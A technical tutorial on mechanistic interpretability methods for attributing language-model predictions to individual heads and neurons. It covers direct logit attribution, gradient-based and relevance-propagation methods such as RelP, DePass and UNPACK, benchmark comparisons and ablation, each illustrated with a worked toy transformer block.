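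Neuron 1 would score +0.525 on "Mary" alone, but it raises the logit of "John" by twice as much. When there is no obvious rival token, a common remedy is vocabulary centring, which subtracts the average unembedding vector from $u_w$ and so measures a token against the average of the vocabulary. If the toy vocabulary has a third token with the vector $(0,0)$, the average is $(2,1)$, the centred vector for "Mary" is $(1,1)$, and neuron 1 scores zero. The same write can therefore support "Mary", oppose it or do neither, depending on the comparison. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) notes that centring does not change a logit difference, because shared offsets cancel.

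*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) splits the scores further, by source position. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and "report" is the word that should decide this. For sentences of this kind, the paper adds up each position's logit scores over all layers and checks how high the deciding word ranks. Across several GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models, this method ranked the word higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting words did. This is encouraging, although agreement with the grammatical rule doesn't prove that the model uses that rule.

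Like the direct effect, the score leaves out whatever later components compute from a write, as Wendler explains in *Direct logit attribution* (2024). It also divides up a logit's value rather than measuring what the logit is sensitive to. *READ* (2026), which studies a video model, notes that a write that only lengthens the final vector gets a score even though normalisation removes its influence. The scores add up in logits but not in probabilities. *IG-Lens* (2026) gets additive shares of the probability by integrating through the normalisation, but it assigns them to layers, not to heads or neurons.

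### Proximity shares

Ferrando and colleagues combine their logit scores with a different kind of number, an unsigned share of how much each term contributed to a vector. They call the combination ALTI-Logit. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use such shares on their own. If $y$ is the sum of several terms, a term's proximity to $y$ is

$$\text{prox}(v,y)=\max\big(\|y\|_1-\|y-v\|_1,\;0\big),$$

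where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. A term's share is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. The shares are never negative and always sum to 1, which makes them convenient for drawing graphs of how information reaches a prediction.

Ferrando and Voita score one sublayer at a time and count the incoming stream as a term. Their method splits attention by head and source position but keeps each feed-forward sublayer whole, which they note is part of why feed-forward sublayers score higher than heads. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) extends the scores to single neurons in an interactive program that lists the neurons that contributed most rather than those with the highest activations.

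For the table, we apply the formula to the toy block's whole output, $(5,2)$.

| Term | Norm | Projection onto update | Direct logit score | Proximity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 0 | 14% |
| Head A | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.263 | 43% |
| Head B | 1.41 | −0.45 | 0.263 | 0% |
| Neuron 1 | 2.83 | 0.89 | −0.525 | 0% |
| Neuron 2 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.525 | 43% |

Neuron 1 gets a share of zero because its first coordinate brings it 2 closer to the output and its second moves it 2 further away. A component can therefore have a share of zero even if it lowered the logit difference as much as any other component raised it.

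The shares also depend on the axes of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary. If we rotate the toy stream so that $(5,2)$ lies along the first axis, head A's share rises from 43% to 73% and neuron 2's falls from 43% to 7%. Norms, projections and logit scores stay the same if we rotate the output direction too.

On the Mary and John prompts, Ferrando and Voita found that the heads with high shares in GPT-2 small were largely those of the known circuit. But a few other heads had high shares on almost every prompt, even those with three different names and no repeated name to detect. These heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita took the difference between the two kinds of prompt. We would expect this, because the score measures closeness to the stream and doesn't take the answer into account.

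### Cancellation and percentages

In the toy block, the two neurons' logit scores cancel, so the feed-forward sublayer scores zero. Large terms with opposite signs are common in real models too. Rana told the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions without using a particular word, which was often the natural answer. On prompts where the word would otherwise have had a probability of at least 80%, the last feed-forward sublayer added an average of 12.4 logits to the word when the model broke the rule and 9.7 when it obeyed. The last attention sublayer subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Each score covers only one token, so other tokens could have shared part of the feed-forward increase.

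Cancellation can also happen inside one component's write. For a prompt ending "The appropriate next action is to", *Sparse Readout Prism* gives the final layer a score of only +0.7 logits. When its method splits the output direction into features, features for verifying and checking contribute +3.5, but features for "assume" and similar verbs offset most of that.

When scores have mixed signs, percentages of the total can't be read as shares. Each toy head supplies 50% of the logit difference, neuron 2 supplies 100% and neuron 1 supplies −100%. If two components contribute +5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1 and their percentages are 5,000% and −4,900%. Dividing by the sum of the absolute scores keeps the percentages below 100%, but they then depend on how finely we split the output. The two toy neurons would get a third each, while the feed-forward sublayer scored as a whole would get zero. It's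 safer to report the scores in logits and give the positive and negative sums separately.

The same problem affects statements about how many heads account for most of an effect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 14 heads of a Qwen model account for half of the direct swing between two labels and 46 account for 80%; for SmolLM3 the numbers are 8 and 45. Its final feed-forward sublayers oppose the switch to the other label. When some terms oppose the change, a few heads can together contribute more than the net change, so a count like this needs a stated denominator.

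### Averaging over prompts

A score from one prompt may be specific to that prompt, so researchers usually average over many. In the Mary and John task, the direction changes with each prompt because it runs from the wrong name to the right one. A head that promotes "Mary" in every prompt scores positively when "Mary" is right and negatively when "John" is, so its average is near zero if the names are balanced. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) recommends varying the correct answer for this reason. It found a head whose scores were misleading because later components erased what the head wrote.

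But the same averaging would hide a component that pushes hard in both directions. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) averages absolute values instead. Across 50 small models trained on a problem about elliptic curves, the second feed-forward sublayer had a mean absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first and 7.5 times that of individual attention heads. Absolute values don't cancel, but noise raises their average, and they don't show which answer a component pushes toward. The table should include the spread as well as the mean, because a component whose scores vary widely around zero can have the same mean as one whose scores are always near zero.

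### Early writes in vocabulary terms

Direct logit attribution tends to favour late layers. An early component may detect a phrase or prepare something for a later head to read. Its write need not point towards any token that the model will predict, so a direct score near zero can be correct. Listing the tokens that an early write promotes can be misleading, because some tokens will always rank highest, whether or not the write has anything to do with vocabulary. In Rana's experiment, applying the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream gave the forbidden word a probability near zero throughout the first 22 of 28 layers.

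One remedy is the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation from each layer into the final layer's representation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* uses a version of it to address a bias that affects early heads. With a learned translation, however, the score reflects what a write of this kind usually comes to represent by the end of the model, and is no longer an exact part of the logit.

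### RACE

In RACE, the method that also treats single coordinates of attention heads as neurons, Wang and colleagues score each neuron by its projection onto the update of its own sublayer, rather than onto a direction taken from the vocabulary. They argue that using a final-token direction means judging early computation by a late-layer standard. They want to find neurons that serve a whole domain, such as writing code, so they record the score at every token the model generates while solving a set of problems. For Qwen3-4B, this came to 98,560 tokens on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, and 705,426 on the mathematics set MATH-500.

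RACE then ranks neurons by a cautious estimate of their average score, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the mean. It treats a neuron's scores as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, and starts from a weak assumption that the mean is zero. With four observations, a neuron that scores 1, 1, 1, 1 gets about 0.21, and one that scores 4, 0, 0, 0 gets zero, although both average 1. With many observations, the gap between the average and the estimate shrinks towards $1.645\,s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. At 98,560 positions that is about half a percent of $s$, so ranking by plain averages would give nearly the same order, except for neurons whose average is tiny compared with $s$. The formula also treats neighbouring tokens of one answer as independent evidence, although they are not independent.

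Neurons that score high on code may just be active on all text. Wang and colleagues therefore rank the neurons on Wikipedia articles too and discard those that also rank near the top there. To test the remaining neurons, they set their activations to zero and measured accuracy. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B after zeroing the 1% of feed-forward neurons in each layer selected for code. HumanEval+ is a second set of Python tasks, not used in the selection, AMC is competition mathematics, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

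| Neurons chosen by | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | MATH-500 | AMC | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none silenced) | 82.3 | 83.5 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 81.4 |
| RACE | 3.2 | 1.2 | 85.4 | 75.1 | 82.4 |
| Average projection | 5.8 | 2.4 | 86.4 | 63.4 | 82.3 |
| Average activation | 11.4 | 12.2 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 82.6 |
| Gradient × activation | 23.8 | 19.5 | 79.2 | 46.3 | 78.5 |
| AttnLRP | 0.0 | 3.1 | 61.4 | 35.1 | 76.4 |
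| Steady opposition to the update | 68.3 | 84.8 | 93.2 | 81.3 | 81.7 |

The two gradient-based methods, gradient × activation and AttnLRP, did much more damage to performance on mathematics. Relative to running the model, they also took over 140 times as much computation, while the projections added 0.63 times as much. But the average activation, which ignores direction, does nearly as well as RACE, and the plain average projection comes even closer, so most of the selectivity evidently doesn't come from the statistics. The comparison also doesn't include a randomly chosen set of neurons.

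The results carried over to other models. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, silencing 1% of feed-forward neurons chosen for mathematics lowered MATH-500 from 86.4 to 56.8 and AMC from 79.9 to 14.2, while MMLU-Redux fell only from 84.7 to 82.7. In Llama 3.1 8B, silencing 50 neurons per layer lowered MATH-500 from 50.4 to 8.8. On OLMo, however, silencing the attention neurons RACE chose hurt mathematics no more than the other tests. The top 1% of attention neurons for code, mathematics and Wikipedia text overlapped by 26%, against 8.5% for feed-forward neurons, so the filter may be removing much of what these domains depend on.

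The choice of tokens to average over matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, silencing the selected neurons left the MBPP+ score at 70.4 instead of 3.2. They attributed this to having fewer observations, but the first token is also an unusual place to look for coding.

Another experiment had a much narrower target, Python comprehensions, which are a compact way to build lists. Silencing ten neurons per layer reduced the number of MBPP+ answers with a comprehension from 55 to 16. Of the answers that still used one, 87.5% were correct, compared with 92.7% before. The 87.5% figure excludes answers that lost their comprehension, and the paper's examples include code that no longer runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the model switched to another style and otherwise coded as well as before.

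A high projection shows that a neuron helped to produce its sublayer's update, but not that the update helped the answer. In the toy feed-forward sublayer, neuron 1 has the higher projection (2 against 1), but it lowers the logit difference, and the sublayer's update contributes nothing to that difference. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the projection as a local measure and use silencing tests to determine its relevance to the output.

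One of those tests shows that the connection can be loose. It used five feed-forward neurons per layer of Qwen3-4B, chosen for mathematics, this time without the Wikipedia filter. Silencing the neurons that RACE ranked highest lowered MATH-500 from 94.4 to 63.6 and AMC from 87.3 to 29.1. Silencing neurons that consistently opposed their sublayer's update lowered these scores to 56.0 and 35.1. With the filter on and 1% of neurons silenced, the opposing neurons made no difference to MATH-500, which suggests that the earlier drops came from silencing neurons that are active on all kinds of text.

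## Tracing a term's contribution through later layers

In the toy block, direct logit attribution gives head A a score of 0.263 for pushing towards "Mary". But head A's output also feeds into both neurons, and through neuron 1 it pushes towards "John". To include such indirect effects, a researcher can alter a component's output and rerun the model, which takes at least one extra run per component. Methods that need less compute calculate these effects from recorded activations and gradients instead, usually for all components at once.

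### Gradients as first-order estimates

The gradient of the logit difference $D$ with respect to a write $v$ is a list of rates. Each number is the rate at which $D$ changes when we nudge one coordinate of $v$ and let every later component respond. A single backward pass computes these rates for all heads and neurons. Gradient times activation multiplies them by the write itself:

$$\text{score}(v)=v\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial v}.$$

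If the rates stayed the same all the way down to zero, removing $v$ would lower $D$ by exactly this score.

Attribution patching applies the same idea to activation patching, a test in which a researcher reruns the model with one activation copied from another prompt. If $v'$ is the component's write on the other prompt, the estimated change in $D$ is

$$(v'-v)\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial v}.$$

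Patching each GPT-2 small neuron separately at each of the 14 tokens of the Mary and John prompt would take 516,096 runs. Attribution patching covers every neuron at every token with two forward passes and one backward pass (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*).

For the toy block, gradient times activation gives −0.41 to the input, −0.41 to head A and 0.82 to head B. These scores sum to zero, although $D$ is 0.525, because the final normalisation makes $D$ independent of the terms' overall scale. Doubling all three terms would double both the final vector and its divisor, leaving $D$ unchanged. The scores correctly measure sensitivity, but they don't divide the logit difference among the terms.

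Saturation causes worse errors. Suppose a component has activation $a=2$, and a later ReLU neuron has activation $\max(0,1-a)$ and lowers $D$ by that amount. The neuron is off, and a small change in $a$ leaves it off, so the gradient is zero. Setting $a$ to 0 would switch the neuron on and lower $D$ by 1, but the first-order estimate of this change is zero.

Attention saturates too. If a head gives two tokens scores of 8 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.9997. Replacing that token's key so that its score falls to 0 would cut the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003. Gradients can therefore make a head's queries and keys look unimportant when the head attends almost entirely to one token.

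### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs from a baseline $v'$ to the actual value $v$:

$$\text{IG}(v)=(v-v')\cdot\int_0^1\left.\frac{\partial D}{\partial v}\right|_{v'+\alpha(v-v')}d\alpha .$$

In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 while $a$ is between 0 and 1, and 0 from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct answer of 1. A computer has to approximate the integral by sampling, and five gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 give an estimate of 0.8.

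If we move only one component along the path, the exact integral equals the full change in $D$ from swapping that component, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But each component then needs its own set of runs, so the method has no advantage over making the swap directly. Moving many components together lets them share the same runs, but then only the sum of their scores has to match the change in $D$.

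The score depends on the choice of baseline. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use activations from a matched sentence as the baseline when they have one (for example, "The parent" for "The parents") and zero otherwise. A neuron equally active on both sentences scores zero against the matched baseline, however much it contributes to predicting a verb.

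The method was designed for a network's inputs, but researchers have adapted it to internal components in several ways. One version interpolates the input embeddings and tracks how a component's activation changes along the way. A simpler version also interpolates the embeddings, but multiplies the component's average gradient by its total change in activation, which is reliable only if the activation changes at a fairly steady rate. A third interpolates the activation directly, as in the formula above. Arora and colleagues used the third version with ten backward passes per calculation, while their preferred alternative, RelP, needs one.

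### Freezing attention, scales and gates

A second family of methods changes the backward pass instead of repeating it. They aim to hold fixed everything that makes the model nonlinear on this prompt, so that each write has a well-defined share of the result.

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, which records every attention weight, every normalisation divisor $\sigma$ and, for each neuron, the ratio $g_k$ of its activation to its pre-activation. With ReLU this ratio is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Next we take the output direction for the logit difference, divided by the final $\sigma$, and call it $t$. At each block, $t$ passes back through the neurons and then through the heads:

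$$t_i^{\text{mid}}=t_i+\frac{\gamma_2}{\sigma_2}\odot\sum_k g_k\,(w_k^{\text{out}}\cdot t_i)\,w_k^{\text{in}}$$

$$t_j^{\text{in}}=t_j^{\text{mid}}+\frac{\gamma_1}{\sigma_1}\odot\sum_h\sum_{i\ge j}\alpha_{ij}^h\,\big(W_O^hW_V^h\big)^{\top}t_i^{\text{mid}}$$

Here $\gamma_1,\sigma_1$ and $\gamma_2,\sigma_2$ belong to the normalisations before attention and before the feed-forward sublayer, with each divisor taken at the position the sublayer reads. The score of any write is its dot product with the direction at the point where the write enters the stream. Early tokens now also get scores, because the second equation carries the direction back from the position of "to" to every position a head read from.

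In the toy block, $t$ is $(0,1)$ divided by 3.808. Neuron 1 writes −1 along $(0,1)$ per unit of activation and reads along $(1,0)$, so it adds $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ before the division. Neuron 2 writes 4 along $(0,1)$ per unit and reads along $(0,0.25)$, so it adds $(0,1)$. The direction after attention is therefore $(-1,2)$ divided by 3.808.

| Term | Direct | Through neuron 1 | Through neuron 2 | Total |
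|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0) | 0 | −0.263 | 0 | −0.263 |
| Head A (2, 1) | 0.263 | −0.525 | 0.263 | 0 |
| Head B (−1, 1) | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.788 |
| Sum | 0.525 | −0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The two heads tied under direct logit attribution. Now head A's direct push towards "Mary" is cancelled by what it drives through the neurons, while head B gets credit for holding neuron 1 down. The totals add up to the logit difference exactly. They already include the neurons' scores, shared out among the terms that fed the neurons, so adding neuron 1's −0.525 to the list would count it twice. (A model with biases needs a row for those too.)

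In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze attention and normalisation in this way to draw graphs of how a small 18-layer language model arrives at a prediction. They replaced the model's neurons with separately trained units, but noted that the same steps work with the neurons themselves.

### RelP

RelP modifies attribution patching by replacing the gradient with a coefficient from a partly frozen backward pass. The rules for that pass come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes a prediction's score back through a network and is designed to keep the total constant.

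| Operation | Held fixed | Score passes through |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | the divisor | the input |
| GELU or SiLU (Swish) | the factor that multiplies the input | the input |
| Attention | the attention weights | the values |
| Product of two readings | nothing | both readings, half each |

RelP's rule for activation functions can give a coefficient with the opposite sign to the function's slope. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by a factor $\Phi(z)$ between 0 and 1, and RelP uses this factor as the coefficient. At $z=-1$, the factor is 0.159, but GELU's slope is −0.083.

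The half rule applies to gated neurons. Take the SwiGLU neuron from earlier, with a gate reading of 2, an up reading of −3 and an activation of about −5.28. With the factor inside Swish frozen, the activation is a constant times the product of the two readings. Because this product is proportional to each reading, gradient times activation assigns −5.28 to each, which adds up to twice the activation. Halving the gradient gives each reading −2.64 and restores the correct total. Arora and colleagues prove that this works for any gated sublayer, and that without it each gated sublayer on a path would double the path's score. A path through ten of them would have a score 1,024 times too large.

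An equal split is the natural choice when nothing distinguishes the two readings, but the proof shows only that the total is correct. Giving 30% to the gate and 70% to the up reading would also preserve the total.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts of the Mary and John type, in which the second prompt swaps the two names. They compared the estimates from RelP and attribution patching with the results of activation patching. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families, RelP improved on attribution patching most for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, and less for attention outputs. These were the outputs of whole sublayers, so the test didn't directly measure how well RelP ranks single heads or neurons. Arora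 and colleagues later used RelP to find small circuits of neurons.

RelP can still fail under saturation. In the example with $\max(0,1-a)$, the later neuron is off, so its frozen gate is 0 and the score is 0, as with the plain gradient. Integrated gradients gets this case right because its path includes values of $a$ at which the neuron is on. RelP does remove noise from slopes that hold only in a tiny neighbourhood, and that noise evidently accounted for much of the error in GPT-2 Large.

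### AttnLRP and DePass

AttnLRP, one of the gradient-based baselines in the RACE experiments, belongs to the same family but doesn't freeze the attention weights. It passes part of the score back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Jantsch and colleagues adopted its softmax rule in Layer-wise Target Propagation, and the rule is easiest to follow there. If $\lambda$ is the output direction carried back through the head's output matrix, the sensitivity to the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

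$$\delta_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,(v_j-r_i)\cdot\lambda,$$

where $r_i$ is the head's average value vector. More attention to $j$ helps only if the value there is better than the average that the head already collects. For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two tokens whose values push $D$ up by 1 and 0, the average is 0.8. The sensitivities are $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ and $0.2\times(-0.8)=-0.16$. With a weight of 0.9997 on the first token they shrink to about 0.0003, so the problem with saturated attention returns.

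Tracing also requires choosing how much of a head's score goes to values and how much to queries and keys. Jantsch and colleagues gave half to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, and split the scores of gated neurons evenly between the gate and up readings. When they varied the weights, scores for input tokens were most accurate with 50–70% on the values and up readings, whereas scores for heads and neurons were most accurate with around 20%. Their even split is a compromise between these two uses.

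*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) runs the calculation forwards. It splits the residual stream into a sum of chosen components, such as one for each head in a block plus one for everything else, and carries each component through the remaining layers as a separate vector. It keeps the attention weights, normalization divisors and neuron activations at their original values. For each neuron, it takes the dot product of each component with the neuron's input weights, applies softmax to the results, and gives each component that share of what the neuron adds to the stream. The components always add up to the original stream.

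Softmax shares are always positive, which changes the scores considerably. In the toy block, neuron 1 receives 1 from the input, 2 from head A and −1 from head B, and DePass assigns them 26%, 71% and 4% of the neuron's write. Neuron 2 receives 0 from the input, but DePass still assigns the input 28% of that neuron's write.

| Term | Proportional shares | DePass |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.263 | 0.011 |
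| Head A | 0 | 0.081 |
| Head B | 0.788 | 0.433 |

Both columns sum to 0.525, so exact reconstruction is not evidence for either set of shares. Head B reduces neuron 1's write. The proportional rule reflects this, but DePass can't, and instead attributes a small share of the write to head B.

Hong and colleagues checked their scores by silencing components of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Accuracy fell faster when they silenced the heads or neurons that DePass ranked highest than when they chose them by attribution patching or activation size. Working forward gives the researcher a whole vector for each component at every later layer, and lets them compare it with any direction of interest. But it takes longer. On long passages, Jantsch and colleagues measured 5,452 seconds for DePass and 129 for their own backward method.

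### UNPACK

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) observe that heads and feed-forward sublayers have the same form, $\phi(S)\,U$, where a function $\phi$ of the scores $S$ selects among the values $U$. For a head, $S$ holds the query-key scores, $\phi$ is softmax, and $U$ holds one value vector per source position. For a feed-forward sublayer, $S$ holds the pre-activations, $\phi$ is the activation function, and $U$ holds one output vector per neuron. Their method, UNPACK, uses this form to pass credit backwards without computing gradients.

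It begins with direct logit attribution, which gives each head, each feed-forward sublayer and the embedding an initial credit. Two stages then alternate. In the first, a component with credit $I$ divides it among its entries, which are source positions for a head and neurons for a feed-forward sublayer:

$$I_i=I\cdot\frac{\phi(S)_i\,(U_i\cdot d)}{\sum_k\phi(S)_k\,(U_k\cdot d)} .$$

The direction $d$ is the logit direction at the first step and the sublayer's own output after that. In the second stage, each entry passes its credit to the earlier components that produced it. A neuron's output vector is a fixed weight, so its credit all goes to the components that wrote its pre-activation, in proportion to what each supplied. A head's entry depends on three things that the model reads from the stream, and UNPACK sends a third of the credit down each of three branches:

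- The key branch goes to the components that wrote at the source position, according to their parts in the key's side of the attention score.
- The query branch stays at the current position and divides the same score by what each component added to the query.
- The value branch returns to the source position and follows what each component added to the value vector.

The stages repeat until all the credit has been assigned to the token embeddings. Recording the branch taken at each stage gives a list of paths. For example, a path might enter one head through its query and another through its value.

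These shares become very large when the terms nearly cancel, so UNPACK keeps the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. For contributions of 5 and −4.9, this reduces the factors from 50 and −49 to 0.63 and −0.62, but they then sum to about 0.01 instead of 1, so nearly all of the net credit is lost. Without a floor, a check on 15 prompts gave results close to chance. Multipliers from 0.2 to 2 all worked about equally well.

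The choice of $d$ matters too. If the toy block sat deep inside a model, neuron 1 would get two-thirds of any credit assigned to the feed-forward sublayer, because its write extends further along the sublayer's output $(3,0)$. It would get that share even if the credit came from a later component that relied on the second coordinate. Similarly, a third of a head's credit goes to its queries, even if the head would have attended to the same place with any query.

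In one of several checks, Chen and colleagues calculated interaction scores, which measure how strongly a component's write alters the scores inside later components, over 1,000 sentences. They then subtracted the write from the input of later attention sublayers or of later feed-forward sublayers, and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. In five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between the interaction scores and the rise in error was 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for feed-forward sublayers. These strong results support the idea that the scores in $S$ are the right place to look for interactions. But the interaction scores come straight from the forward pass, before any credit moves backwards, so this check does not test the recursion or its equal thirds.

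A separate test applied the recursion to the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. By altering individual connections, Wang and colleagues had found that heads which suppress the repeated name act on the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. Starting from the copying heads, UNPACK found the suppressing heads through the query branch in 100% of cases, with a median rank of 1, and through the key branch in 48%, with a median rank of 10. It also recovered the circuit's other two main connections through the correct branch at least 95% of the time, with median ranks of 3 or better. The rankings exclude first-block heads, which receive high credit on almost any prompt.

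A second circuit, which makes GPT-2 small complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, gave a similar result. For each of four known connections, UNPACK ranked at least one of the expected components in the top four, again with the first block excluded. This standard is lenient because it counts only the best-ranked component in each group. For example, one feed-forward sublayer was expected to depend on six heads, and their ranks ran from 2 to 31.

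### How the methods compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark offers a common test. A method scores the connections between heads and feed-forward sublayers, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring fraction and replaces the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. It then measures how far the model's behaviour is from normal, averaged over many sizes of circuit, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1, taking all but RelP's from the benchmark's own paper:

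| Method | Mary and John task | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
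| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On average, RelP only ties with attribution patching, the oldest and simplest of the serious contenders, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method here. The RelP figures are also for its best-performing variant. Integrated gradients did no better, despite its extra passes. The choice of what to score seems to matter more than the scoring method. Attribution patching averaged 0.45 when it scored whole components instead of the connections between them.

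This tie is hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.006 and 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. The two tests differ in model, components and measure of success, since the benchmark depends only on how the components are ranked, while a correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores. Attribution patching may also work in some models and fail in others. Before relying on it, a researcher should actually patch a sample of components and compare the results with its estimates.

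Jantsch and colleagues compared their own method with patching on 200 prompts of the Mary and John type. They patched all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was 0.905 among the heads that had an effect, but only 0.39 over all heads, because around 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. The method's ranking is therefore good for choosing which heads to test, but its lower ranks mean little.

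The methods rank differently again when they score input tokens. Chen and colleagues set the token embeddings in 300 sentences to zero one by one in GPT-2 small, once starting with the most important token and once with the least important, and measured the area between the two probability curves. UNPACK scored 0.085, information flow routes 0.084 and AttnLRP 0.066. A variant of AttnLRP that freezes the attention weights scored 0.049, and a random order −0.001. Information flow routes scored almost as high as UNPACK without using the predicted token. In a similar test on factual sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, Jantsch and colleagues found that it did worse than random.

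The choice of which output to explain can matter more than the choice of method. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, so if a method's contributions sum to the output, they must add up to that large negative number. AttnLRP's ranking beat the reverse order in only 6% of cases with raw logits, but in 99% of sentences with vocabulary centring, which removes the offset shared across the vocabulary.

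### Why a head attended where it did

Freezing leaves out any effect a component has by changing the frozen values. The frozen trace gave head A in the toy block a score of zero, but removing the head and recomputing everything raises $D$ from 0.525 to 1.372, because the final vector becomes shorter and the divisor falls from 3.808 to 1.458. Freezing the gates similarly hides a component's effect on any neuron it keeps switched off.

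Attention is the most serious omission. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one example, their 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" from its first letter, and the word "National" appears to have hardly any influence. They suspect that the word's main role is to steer attention.

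Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap by splitting the attention score itself. If the normalised stream is a sum of terms $c_m$ at the query position and $c_n$ at the key position, then before softmax

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\sum_m\sum_n\frac{(W_Q\,c_{m,i})\cdot(W_K\,c_{n,j})}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Each term corresponds to a pair of items, one from each position. The identity holds for the writes of heads and neurons, but Kamath and colleagues use features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates the stream as a sum of a few recognisable directions plus an error term. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each link between features, so that researchers know which heads' scores to examine.

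In their clearest example, Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt says red. With attention frozen, the graphs for both prompts showed strong input from "banana" but did not explain why the answers differed. Different heads carried the information in the two cases. Pairs of yellow and banana features raised the scores of one group of heads and lowered those of the other, and pairs of red and banana features did the reverse. When the researchers weakened a yellow feature and added a red one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

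Another prompt mentions "Aunt Sally", and the model later has to continue "Aunt" with her name. The frozen graph showed little more than that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". The split scores showed that the heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Suppressing the features for aunts' and uncles' names in the keys made the model predict other typical aunts' names. This required intervening on 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when the attention of the remaining heads was frozen, evidently because some of those heads had been compensating.

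The split explains a head's scores, but the weights also depend on how the scores compare across positions. A pair of features that adds 5 to every token's score would top the list for each token without changing any weight. Chen and colleagues avoid this by basing their interaction scores on how much a component's part of the score varies across source positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative terms at the positions that a head ignored, but they have to pick out the important ones by hand. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they could also show that heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but the autoencoder's error terms hid most of how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

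## Removing or replacing a component to measure its effect

The most direct way to find out how much a prediction depends on a head or neuron is to change its output and run the model again. This avoids having to freeze attention or treat neurons as linear, because the whole model can respond. But the answer depends on how the experiment is set up, and the researcher has five things to choose:

1. a metric, such as the logit difference $D$ between "Mary" and "John"
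2. a component, which can be one head or neuron, a whole sublayer or a group
3. the token positions at which to change its output
4. a replacement value for that output
5. the prompts to run, and any comparison prompts that supply the replacement

The researcher then runs each prompt with and without the replacement, subtracts, and reports both the average effect and its spread over the prompts.

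A head can contribute to a model's answers at some tokens and not at others. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, set one head of Qwen2.5-7B to zero at every token, which damaged the model's answers to sums with clock times. Restoring the head on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it on the answer's tokens repaired 6%.

### Removing head A from the toy block

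Without head A, the stream after attention in the toy block is $(1,0)+(-1,1)=(0,1)$. Neuron 1 reads 0 and writes nothing, while neuron 2 reads 0.25 and writes $(0.5,1)$. The output is $(0.5,2)$, whose root mean square is 1.458, so $D=2/1.458=1.372$.

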